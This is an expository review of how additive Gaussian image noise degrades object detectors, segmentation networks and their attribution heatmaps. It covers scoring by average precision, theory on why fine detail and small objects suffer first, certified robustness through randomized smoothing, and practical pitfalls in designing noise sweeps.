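# Robustness of object detectors and segmentation networks to Gaussian image noise: measuring the loss of accuracy and testing whether explanations survive

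## Gaussian noise, object detectors and attribution maps

An object detector is robust to Gaussian noise to the extent that it still finds and labels objects correctly when random errors disturb the pixels of its input images. Cameras produce similar errors, especially in dim light, and researchers imitate them by adding random numbers to the pixel values of clean images. Engineers build detectors into cars, drones, robots and surveillance systems, where missing a pedestrian matters. They often also want to know which parts of an image led the detector to report an object, and attribution methods show this as a heatmap. Noise can damage both the detections and the heatmaps.

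### The noise model

A digital colour image is an array of numbers x, one for each pixel in each of the red, green and blue channels. Additive Gaussian noise turns it into a new array y:

y = x + n, with n ~ N(0, σ²)

The computer draws a separate noise value n for every pixel and channel from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Because the mean is zero, the noise makes the image neither brighter nor darker on average. The draws are independent, so knowing the error at one pixel doesn't help predict the error at the next. About two thirds of the errors are smaller than σ in magnitude, and roughly one in twenty is larger than 2σ.

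The Gaussian noise model is appealing largely because it has a single setting, σ. Makarichev, Tsekhmystro and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Improvement of Vehicle and Human Localization and Classification*, tested detectors on aerial photographs and chose this model partly because noise that varies with brightness, or that spreads across neighbouring pixels, allows endless combinations of parameters. They accept that noise in a real camera can have both properties.

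Repeating a noise experiment requires knowing the pixel scale as well as σ, because software stores pixel values either from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1, and σ is in the same units. On the 0 to 1 scale, a σ of 0.1 produces heavy grain, equivalent to 0.1 × 255 = 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. If the pixels are instead stored from 0 to 255, the same σ is a tenth of one brightness step, and rounding to whole numbers would remove almost all of the noise.

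Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, avoids the ambiguity. It compares the largest possible pixel value, MAX, with the mean squared error (MSE) between the noisy and the clean image, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

For additive Gaussian noise, the MSE is σ² on average, so the PSNR formula becomes 20 · log₁₀(MAX / σ). Noise with σ = 25.5 at MAX = 255 and noise with σ = 0.1 at MAX = 1 both give a ratio of 10 and a PSNR of 20 dB. A lower PSNR means stronger distortion, and doubling σ lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB.

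| σ (0 to 255) | σ (0 to 1) | PSNR | Judgement of Makarichev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.020 | 34.2 dB | hardly noticeable |
| 15 | 0.059 | 24.6 dB | clearly visible |
| 25 | 0.098 | 20.2 dB | extreme, rare in practice |
| 50 | 0.196 | 14.2 dB | unrealistic, though common in denoising papers |

These figures describe the noise as sampled. The noise that reaches the network can be weaker, because software clips pixel values outside the permitted range and usually resizes the image. In the tests of *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), shrinking strongly noisy images by area averaging recovered nearly 50 percentage points of accuracy.

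### What the networks return

An object detector returns a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each object it detects. An instance segmentation network also returns a mask for each object, which is the set of pixels the object covers. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel but does not separate objects, so two overlapping cars form one patch of "car". The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also covers panoptic segmentation, which combines the instance and semantic tasks.

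One-stage detectors are one of three broad designs, and the best known is YOLO. Introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), it lays a grid over the image and predicts boxes, confidences and class probabilities for all cells in one pass through the network. Several cells may report the same object, so most versions finish with non-maximum suppression, which deletes a box if it overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one.

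A two-stage detector first finds regions that may contain an object. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a small network proposes these regions without regard to the kind of object, and a second stage classifies each region and refines its box. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) keeps both stages and adds a parallel branch that predicts a mask inside each box.

Transformer detectors predict the whole list of objects at once. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) presents one such model, RT-DETR. Its encoder combines image features from several scales, and the model selects a fixed number of these features as starting guesses, or queries. A decoder then refines the queries, layer by layer, into classes and boxes, without non-maximum suppression.

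The differences between these designs have since narrowed. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, removed non-maximum suppression from the standard output path of a YOLO model too. All these designs have a backbone, the stack of layers that turns pixels into features, and pixel noise has to pass through it before it can affect a box, a class or a mask.

### How to score a detection

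A predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly, so scoring a detector requires a rule for how much overlap is enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. A prediction is a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a true object reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.50. Any other prediction is a false positive, and a true object without a match is a false negative. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found.

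*A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) uses a typical evaluation protocol. The program goes through the predictions from most to least confident and matches them one to one with the true objects, so each object can match only one prediction. Suppose a picture contains three cars, A, B and C, and a detector returns four boxes labelled "car".

| Box | Confidence | IoU | Result at threshold 0.50 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
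|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 with A | true positive | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 with A | false positive (duplicate) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 with B | true positive | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 with C | false positive | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Each row gives one point on a curve of precision against recall. Average precision, or AP, is the area under that curve after a smoothing step: at every level of recall r, the program takes the best precision available at r or beyond. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) gives the definition as

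AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr, where p(r) is the highest precision at any recall of r or more.

In the example, p is 1 for the first third of the recall axis, 2/3 for the second third, and 0 for the last third, because the detector never found car C. AP is therefore 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, or about 0.56. mAP is the mean of AP over all classes.

If noise shifts box 3 sideways until its IoU with car B is 0.45, the box becomes a false positive and AP drops to 0.33, the same as if the detector had missed the car. If noise leaves the box in place but lowers its confidence to 0.25, below that of the false box 4, AP drops only to 0.50. If noise lowers all four confidences without changing their order, AP stays the same, although a product that shows only boxes above a fixed confidence might lose several of them.

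AP depends on the threshold as well as the detector. At 0.75, only box 1 in the original table still counts as a correct detection, and AP is 0.33. COCO, a widely used benchmark of everyday photographs, averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which gives 0.37 here. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark uses only 0.50, so its scores are higher and can't be compared directly with COCO's.

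Mask AP is calculated like box AP, except that the IoU measures the overlap of pixel masks instead of rectangles. One Mask R-CNN model that He and colleagues tested reached a mask AP of 35.7 on COCO's percentage scale, but 58.0 at the 0.50 IoU threshold and 37.8 at 0.75. Semantic segmentation has no separate objects to match, so the usual score is the IoU of each class's pixels, averaged over the classes.

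AP also depends on settings outside the network. When Zhao and colleagues raised the confidence threshold for keeping a YOLOv8 model's boxes from 0.001 to 0.05, its COCO AP fell from 52.9 to 51.2 on the same images. A comparison of clean and noisy images therefore has to keep such thresholds fixed. Benchmarks that cover many kinds of image corruption summarize AP in the averages mPC and rPC, which still reflect only what AP measures.

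### Attribution maps

An attribution map is a heatmap showing how much each part of an image contributed to one output of a model. For a classifier, that output is usually the score of one class. A detector returns many boxes, so each map must be made for a particular box. It might show which pixels raised the "person" score of the third box, or which ones determined the position of its left edge. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) reviews the methods for detectors, most of which developed from methods for classifiers.

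Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. They run the image forward through the network, then work backwards to compute the derivative of the chosen score with respect to each pixel. They are fast because they need only one backward pass. Related methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, also work backwards but replace the raw derivative with rules that distribute the score from layer to layer.

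Class activation maps work at a coarser level. Deep inside a convolutional network, each channel of a layer forms a small map A of where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, the most familiar version, takes the gradient of the chosen score with respect to each of these maps and averages it over all positions, which yields one weight α per channel. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

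heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad classify Grad-CAM as a gradient method, which is fair because its weights come from gradients. But Grad-CAM produces a smooth blob over a region, whereas a pixel gradient produces scattered dots.

Masking methods hide parts of the image, run the model again and record how the output changes, without using the network's internals. RISE averages a large number of random masks, weighting each by the score the model produced under it, so regions whose presence goes with high scores come out bright. LIME instead fits a simple linear model to the responses. Masking tests real changes in the output, and Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad consider this an advantage over gradients. However, a single map needs many passes through the network. Both approaches have versions for detectors, including D-RISE, which uses masks, and ODAM, which uses gradients.

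An attribution map is stable if it changes little when the input changes, and faithful if it identifies the parts of the image on which the output depends. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable but would not show what the detector relied on. A faithful map should change if noise has made the detector rely on something else.

### Three uses of the same noise

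Gaussian noise turns up in this field in three roles, and papers do not always keep them apart.

In the first approach, the tester treats noise as damage, adding it to a finished model's input and measuring what goes wrong. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) built such a benchmark in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, with 15 kinds of image corruption at five severity levels each. They ask developers not to train on any of the 15, because the benchmark should measure how a model copes with corruption it has not seen before.

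Noise can also be training material. A developer who adds it to the training images hopes that the network will learn to ignore it. Makarichev and colleagues did this with six YOLO models, retraining each one separately at seven noise levels from σ = 3 to σ = 25 and testing it at the level it had trained on. That is a sensible way to find out how much such training can achieve, but the result does not predict how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of noise. (The "denoising" in the name of some transformer detectors, such as DN-DETR, is a different matter: there the developers disturb the true boxes during training and leave the pixels alone.)

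In its remaining role, Gaussian noise is a component of another method. SmoothGrad adds noise to many copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps, which removes much of their speckle. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, a proof guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the original image can change that answer. In both methods, the user chooses σ and deliberately adds noise to an image that may have been clean.

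Most of the evidence on detectors comes from studies that treat noise as damage to the image. It bears on two questions: how much accuracy a detector or segmentation network loses as σ rises, and whether an attribution map computed from the noisy image still shows what the network relied on.

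## What theory predicts and what it can guarantee

Calculus describes fairly well how very weak noise changes a confidence score or a heatmap. Stronger noise is harder to analyse. The arguments about it are partial, and most were developed for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Proofs exist, but they apply to a modified model and to disturbances far smaller than ordinary image noise.

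### Weak noise and the confidence score

Let f(x) be a detector's confidence in one particular box, and let g be its gradient, the list of derivatives of f with respect to each of the d pixel values. If the noise n is weak enough, the score changes along a straight line:

f(x + n) − f(x) ≈ g₁n₁ + g₂n₂ + …, summed over all d values

Each term is a normal random number, so the sum is normal too, with mean zero. The score therefore varies with a standard deviation of σ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Doubling σ doubles this standard deviation.

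Suppose a product shows only boxes with a confidence above 0.25, and the jitter has a standard deviation of 0.05. A box at 0.30 disappears whenever its score falls by more than one standard deviation, which happens in about 16% of noise draws. A box at 0.90 would have to fall by 13 standard deviations to disappear. Weak noise should therefore remove mainly detections that were already doubtful, and push some false boxes from just below the threshold to just above it.

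The way most detectors compute confidence adds to this effect. They pass a raw score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope at confidence s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but less than 0.05 at 0.95. The same small change in the raw score therefore moves a confidence of 0.5 about five times as far as a confidence of 0.95.

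In a segmentation network, the calculation applies to the gap between the two highest class scores at a pixel. The pixel's label changes when jitter closes the gap. Gaps tend to be narrow where two objects meet, so the first errors should appear along outlines.

In a first-order approximation, noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the average score does not change. AP can still fall because these random changes can rank false boxes above true ones. A general loss of confidence comes only from the second-order term, which shifts the average score by σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of the score f with respect to each pixel value. That shift is a hundred times larger at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 0.01.

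At the noise levels used in most tests, even two terms of a Taylor expansion are not enough to predict the change in a detector's score. The length of a Gaussian noise vector is almost always close to σ√d. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has d = 1,228,800 values, so noise with σ = 0.08 (about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale) moves the image a distance of about 89. The gradient at the clean image describes the score locally and may be inaccurate at that distance. Confidence also can't leave the range from 0 to 1, and non-maximum suppression can switch abruptly from one box to another.

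### Why fine detail goes first

A second argument is less exact but also holds for strong noise. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. The low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and the high frequencies carry edges and texture. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared the strength of natural images and Gaussian noise across frequencies. Natural images have most of their strength at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all of them. As σ rises, the noise therefore overtakes fine detail before broad shapes.

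Simple averaging leads to the same conclusion about small objects. The mean of N noisy pixels has an error of σ/√N. With σ = 0.1, the error in average brightness is 0.0005 for a 200 by 200 pixel object, 0.01 for a 10 by 10 pixel object, and 0.1 for a one-pixel detail. A network that pools information over an object has much less to pool when the object is small.

Losing fine detail matters only if networks rely on it, and Yin and colleagues showed that classifiers can do so. They trained ImageNet classifiers on images with the low frequencies removed. The classifiers exceeded 50% accuracy, even though the remaining patterns were almost invisible to people. In another experiment, they added one wave at a time to the test images, always at the same strength, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. Ordinary classifiers were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

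A filter that blocks high frequencies removes useful detail along with the noise, and it lets low-frequency noise through. Placing one in front of a ResNet-50 classifier raised accuracy under Gaussian noise only from 44.9% to 49.0% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.2% to 70.8%.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, connected the frequency argument to the gradient by taking the Fourier transform of g. Their transform preserves length, so the variance σ²‖g‖² is also a sum over frequencies, with one term for the model's sensitivity to each frequency. White noise weights these terms equally, but coarser-grained noise gives more weight to the low frequencies, so two detectors with the same ‖g‖ could respond to it quite differently. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend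 on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

The spectrum of a corruption does not fully predict how it affects accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, expecting better results in fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46%, against 74% for an ordinary classifier. They tested only classifiers and did not vary object size, so the claim that accuracy falls most for small objects is a prediction to be tested on detectors.

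### From an error rate to the nearest error

Most of the distance of 89 is harmless. An image can be treated as a point in a space with d dimensions, and the images that a model gets wrong form a region of that space. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked how far a clean image is from this region if noise moves it there with probability μ.

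Their answer assumes that the boundary of the region is flat. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary then matters, and that part is a single normal number with standard deviation σ. An error occurs when it exceeds the distance D to the boundary. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. Then

μ = Φ(−D/σ), and so D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

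With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The formula does not contain d, but the length of the noise depends on it. For a small CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the noise is about 5.5 long, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. For a 640 by 640 colour image, the noise is nearly 500 times as long as that distance.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the decision boundary is about √d times as far away along a random direction as along the shortest path, where d is the number of input dimensions. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for Gaussian noise. This explains why a classifier can tolerate heavy noise and still fail on a tiny change chosen by an attacker. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*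 (2020) describes the same pattern in plots of real networks, where the boundary looks far away in most random slices.

The proof assumes that the boundary is very nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure its curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary from either side without crossing it. For purely random noise, their theorem requires the ball's radius to be at least 5d times the distance to the boundary, or six million times for the 640 by 640 image. Real networks seem unlikely to meet this condition everywhere, but the predicted ratio closely matched the measurements on the deep networks they tested, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

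Ford and colleagues tested their formula by searching for nearby errors with a gradient-based attack. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most test images lay close to the predicted line. One exception was a classifier of handwritten digits. Training had made it more robust to small attacks but no more robust to noise, which would not happen if the boundary were flat. For one photograph of a panda, the formula used the rate at which noise produced the label "miniature poodle" to predict that error at a distance of 0.246. The attack found that label at 0.189, but found a different wrong label at 0.024.

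For one object in one image, the formula Φ(−D/σ) predicts how the miss rate changes with the noise level σ. If a detector misses a car in 1% of draws at σ = 0.08, D is 0.186. Halving σ should then reduce the miss rate to about two in a million, and doubling it should raise the rate to 12%. With a flat boundary, the predicted miss rate always stays below one half. Strong enough noise makes any detector miss nearly everything, so the flat-boundary approximation must fail before the noise gets that strong.

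The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies, without any assumption about the boundary, that at least half of the *noisy* images lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error. It applies to any set of errors, including a detector's misses. In the car example, at least half of the noisy versions are within 0.19 of one in which the detector misses the car.

All these results assume that noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Ford and colleagues found that a slight departure from this assumption greatly reduced accuracy in one case. Their classifier, trained on noisy images, reached 57% accuracy on the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise when their software added the noise directly. It reached only 10% on the benchmark's own copies, which are stored as compressed JPEG files, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

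### Why a heatmap can change while the detection stays

A gradient map is a picture of g, so its response to noise depends on how g itself changes. For weak noise,

g(x + n) − g(x) ≈ H n,

where H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of f. Each entry measures how much the gradient at one pixel value changes when another pixel value changes. The mean squared length of the change in the map is σ² times the sum of all squared entries of H. The score thus depends on the slope of f and the map on its curvature, and a function can have a gentle slope and strong curvature in the same place.

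In many networks the Hessian is the wrong tool. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from such units divides the space of images into regions, and within each region the raw score is exactly linear. There the Hessian is zero, and noise that stays inside the region leaves the gradient map untouched. When the noise switches a unit on or off, the image enters another region and the map jumps. (A sigmoid on top of the raw score only multiplies the whole map by one number, which makes no difference once software has rescaled the heatmap.)

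Small amounts of noise can reverse an explanation while barely changing the score it explains. Suppose a score is the larger of two pixel values, which a network can compute with one ReLU unit as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). If x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.49, the score is 0.50 and the gradient map is (1, 0), which attributes the score entirely to the first pixel. If noise raises x₂ by 0.02, the score rises only to 0.51, but the map becomes (0, 1), which attributes it entirely to the second pixel.

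Both maps are correct, since each identifies the pixel whose value sets the score at that moment. A change in a gradient map is therefore only weak evidence that the detector has started to rely on something else, because two parts of an object may already have supported the detection almost equally well.

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove that for a network with smooth activations, adding noise to the input changes the gradient map by at most Λσ√d on average. They compute the constant Λ from the sizes of the network's weight matrices. The proof does not cover ReLU units, because their slope jumps.

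Coarser explanation maps should change less under noise. Grad-CAM averages gradients over each activation map, which cancels some of the jumps in the gradients, but noise also changes the activation maps that the method combines.

### What SmoothGrad explains

SmoothGrad, the average of gradient maps over noisy copies, appears to clean up the explanation of a model, but strictly speaking it explains another one. Averaging and differentiating give the same result in either order, so

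average of ∇f(x + z) = ∇F(x), where F(x) = average of f(x + z).

Here z is the noise that the user adds, ∇ is the gradient, and F is a smoothed model whose output is the average score over all noisy copies. SmoothGrad is the gradient map of F, apart from the sampling error that comes from using a finite number of copies.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input smooths the abrupt changes in a ReLU network's gradient. In the two-pixel example, the disturbance reverses the map without averaging, but SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 reduces this to a small shift, from (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53).

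Ye and Farnia prove more generally that if f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gradient of F changes by at most L/σ per unit. This guarantees stability, but only usefully for small disturbances. The gradient of F can't be longer than L, so two SmoothGrad maps can never differ by more than 2L, and the bound adds information only for disturbances shorter than 2σ. With σ = 0.15, that means a length below 0.3, while the noise in the 640 by 640 example had a length of 89.

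Their main theorem concerns another kind of stability, which is how much the map changes when one image in the *training set* changes. They prove that the upper bound on this change falls towards zero as σ grows. The upper bound on the distance between the smoothed map and the ordinary gradient map, which they call the fidelity error, rises in proportion to σ. A user who wants maps that depend less on the particular training images has to accept maps that describe the original network less closely.

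Experiments are needed to show whether the errors themselves move in opposite directions, as their upper bounds do. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 classifiers on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared the 500 strongest pixels in the two classifiers' saliency maps. The IoU of these pixel sets was 0.061 for plain gradients and 0.122 for SmoothGrad with σ at 15% of the pixel range, so smoothing doubled the agreement but left it poor. The distance between the smoothed and ordinary maps grew steadily with σ, which is consistent with the theory.

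Fidelity in this sense is also narrower than faithfulness. It measures closeness to the plain gradient, which may not predict well how the model's output would change if a whole region of the image were removed.

### Guarantees for labels and boxes

Smoothing the output of a model instead of its heatmap yields guarantees about its decisions. For the majority vote of randomized smoothing, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a share p of the votes, above one half, then no change to the image shorter than

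R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this certified radius is 0.58. The formula is the one that Ford and colleagues use, with p in place of 1 − μ. For them it was an estimate that depends on a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier it is a proven minimum, because a flat boundary turns out to be the worst case.

Votes work for labels, but the edge of a box is a number. The obvious substitute is the mean position over all noisy copies, and it gives poor guarantees, because a few wild predictions can drag a mean a long way. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median. They prove that a disturbance shorter than ε can move it only to somewhere between two percentiles of the positions found around the undisturbed image:

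lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ).

For a disturbance of length σ, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. If the left edge of a box in a 640-pixel-wide image is normally distributed across the noisy copies, with a mean of 320 and a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the median edge must stay between about 317 and 323. The guarantee for the mean uses only the fact that the edge lies between 0 and 640, so it allows any position from 102 to 538.

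Applying this to a detector takes extra steps, because the number and order of the boxes vary from one noisy copy to the next. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by class and by location in a 3 by 3 grid, sort them within each group and fill the gaps with placeholder values. They treat the class label as a fifth coordinate and certify it only if its upper and lower bounds agree. A box counts as certifiably correct if even the worst box within the bounds has an IoU of more than 0.5 with the true box.

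They tested the method on 5,000 COCO images, with σ = 0.25, disturbances shorter than 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies of each image. The results are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.50, in percent:

| Detector | Original | Smoothed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

Smoothing alone removes about a third or more of the accuracy, and almost none of the remaining accuracy is guaranteed. Most of it depends on a denoising network that cleans each noisy copy of the image before the detector processes it. Without the denoiser, the smoothed YOLOv3 scores 9.5 and the certified score is 0.4. A σ of 0.25 equals 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than the level of 50 that Makarichev and colleagues considered unrealistic. The base detectors were not trained on noise.

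The smoothed detector's true robustness may be much better than 4.2. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it directly, recall fell by only 1.1%, so they conclude that their bound is probably loose. However, their attack used only 20 steps and five noise samples per step, and a stronger one might reduce recall further.

### Guarantees for pixels and heatmaps

The figures for segmentation are much better. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) take a separate vote for each pixel and let the model abstain wherever the leading class's share of the vote does not exceed a chosen threshold τ. All remaining pixels have the same certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). If the model could not abstain, a single unstable pixel could prevent certification of the whole image.

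The number of pixels also creates a statistical problem. Each certificate is based on a sample of votes, so it has a small chance of being wrong. A street scene from the Cityscapes dataset has about two million pixels, so a risk of one in a thousand per pixel could mean two thousand false certificates. Fischer and colleagues apply a standard correction for multiple tests, which keeps the risk of even one false certificate in an image below one in a thousand.

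On 100 Cityscapes images at full resolution, the smoothed model labelled 88% of pixels correctly with a certified radius of 0.17 and abstained on 11%. An ordinary model labelled 97% correctly. Mean IoU over classes fell further, from 0.81 to 0.59. Nearly all of that loss comes from the base network, which Fischer and colleagues trained on noise and which scored 0.57 before smoothing. In their example image, the model abstains mainly where classes meet, which is consistent with the first-order argument.

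Their results also support the frequency argument. With σ = 0.50, certified accuracy at full resolution dropped to 34%. When they halved the width and height of each noisy image before segmenting it, accuracy at the same σ was 86%, because shrinking averages out much of the noise. Later papers, including *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) and *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), build on the same framework.

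Dividing a heatmap's pixels into important and unimportant turns it into a kind of segmentation. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) do this by marking the top K% of pixels in the heatmap of each noisy copy of the image, then apply the voting scheme of Fischer and colleagues. A certified pixel stays either in or out of the top K% under every disturbance within the radius. They tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images, σ = 0.15 and a radius of 0.10.

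For maps at full image resolution, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Plain gradients and three related methods had almost none. This fits the analysis of ReLU regions, since plain gradients jump from region to region while RISE averages the model's responses to many masks. Most methods did better when Anani and colleagues computed coarser maps at the last layer.

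At the last layer, plain gradients gave nearly the same grid pattern for every noisy copy and therefore certified very well. But in a test with four images side by side, the same maps located the right image no better than chance. Anani and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness separately, by deleting the certified pixels and recording the drop in confidence. At full image resolution, RISE and relevance propagation did best on that measure as well. These results are for classifiers, whose maps explain one label per image rather than one of many boxes.

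### How far the guarantees reach

Certified radii look small compared with the length of ordinary image noise. The table's last column gives the σ, on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, at which random noise would be as long as the certified radius. The detection row assumes a 640 by 640 pixel input.

| Certificate | Image size | Largest radius cited | Length of noise with σ = 0.08 | σ of noise as long as the radius |
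|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (Chiang and colleagues) | 640 × 640 | 0.36 | 89 | 0.08 steps |
| Segmentation (Fischer and colleagues) | 1024 × 2048 | 0.82 | 201 | 0.08 steps |
| Heatmaps (Anani and colleagues) | 224 × 224 | 0.10 | 31 | 0.07 steps |

Each certificate covers random noise of less than a tenth of a brightness step, which is invisible and would be erased by rounding. The segmentation radius of 0.82 comes from a stricter setting than the one above, with 77% of pixels correct at a quarter of the original width and height. Adding more noise during smoothing doesn't solve this. To certify a length of 89 with 99.9% of the votes, σ would need to be about 29 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would leave nothing of the image.

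The comparison is unfair to smoothing in one respect, because a certificate covers every disturbance within its radius, including the most harmful one, and random noise is almost never the most harmful. By the √d argument, a detector can be safe against random noise whose norm is hundreds of times its certified radius. The certificates measure robustness to attacks, so the effect of camera noise has to be measured by experiment.

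The guarantees also hold only for the smoothed model. A proof about the median of 2,000 passes does not cover a detector that processes each frame once, and few products could run that many passes per frame. Similarly, the certificate for heatmaps covers the vote over noisy maps, not the single map that a user would normally see.

For random noise, sampling gives a more useful guarantee, and it applies to the original detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian in all of 1,000 independent noisy copies of an image, then with 95% confidence it misses that pedestrian in fewer than 0.3% of draws at that σ. The guarantee holds for any network, whatever the shape of its decision boundary, but only for that image and noise level.

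## How to design a fair noise sweep

A noise sweep runs a model on the same images at a series of noise levels, starting from zero. Two laboratories can test the same detector at "σ = 30" and still get quite different curves, because σ alone does not determine how much noise reaches the network, and the scoring software's settings also affect the measured accuracy.

### The scale and range of σ

Normalization creates a third pixel scale, besides the two common ones, on which the same σ means a different amount of noise. Before the network processes an image, most software subtracts the average of the training images and divides by their standard deviation, which for ImageNet is about 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale. Noise with σ = 0.1 added after this step amounts to only 0.0225 in the original pixels, or about 6 brightness steps instead of 25.5. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests a new kind of image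 network, uses a safer order: scale the pixels to the 0 to 1 range, add the noise, clip, convert to 8 bits, and normalize last.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as strong noise. In their drone study, Makarichev and colleagues stopped at σ = 25 on the 0 to 255 scale. Noise below σ = 5 had rarely done noticeable harm in their earlier experiments, and they cite camera measurements in which a PSNR below 30 dB, or even below 25 dB, is quite likely in practice. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) calls σ = 0.1 mild, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 strong on the 0 to 1 scale, after preliminary trials that matched the visible damage to that of other corruptions. Its mild noise is already slightly stronger than the strongest noise in the drone study. *ConwayNet* goes up to σ = 1.20, which turns about two thirds of mid-grey pixels pure black or white.

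The range of noise levels should depend on the purpose of the test. A sweep meant to represent a particular camera has to cover the PSNR values that camera produces. Finding the noise level at which a detector fails usually requires stronger noise than that.

### Before or after resizing

Suppose a photograph is 1280 pixels wide and the detector takes images 640 pixels wide. The tester adds noise with σ = 30 to the full-size photograph, and the software then shrinks it by area averaging, which replaces each 2 by 2 block with its mean. Averaging four independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 30/√4 = 15, so the detector receives an image with a PSNR of 24.6 dB. If the tester shrinks the photograph before adding the noise, σ stays at 30 and the PSNR is 18.6 dB.

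Shrinking an image by a factor s divides σ by roughly s if the software averages all the pixels it merges. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) applies this rule to classifiers, where going from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about 34% of the noise energy in each pixel, a gain of 4.7 dB. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only one pixel from each block, so σ remains 30. Plain bilinear interpolation uses at most four source pixels, however large the reduction. When it shrinks an image from 2560 to 640 pixels, σ falls from 30 to 15, while area averaging would reduce it to 7.5.

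Enlarging a noisy image also changes its noise. Michaelis and colleagues resize COCO images so that the shorter edge has 800 pixels, which enlarges a typical 640 by 480 photograph by two thirds. Bilinear interpolation then averages the noise of neighbouring pixels, which lowers σ by about a third but makes the noise coarser. A YOLO model with a 640-pixel input receives the same photograph with its fine noise almost unchanged. Since networks differ in their sensitivity to coarse and fine noise, a comparison of the two detectors partly measures the effect of resizing.

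Even the choice of software library can matter. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) treats differences between libraries as a type of corruption. Its benchmark, ImageNet-S, combines three common image decoders and six resizing methods, and varies one while holding the other fixed.

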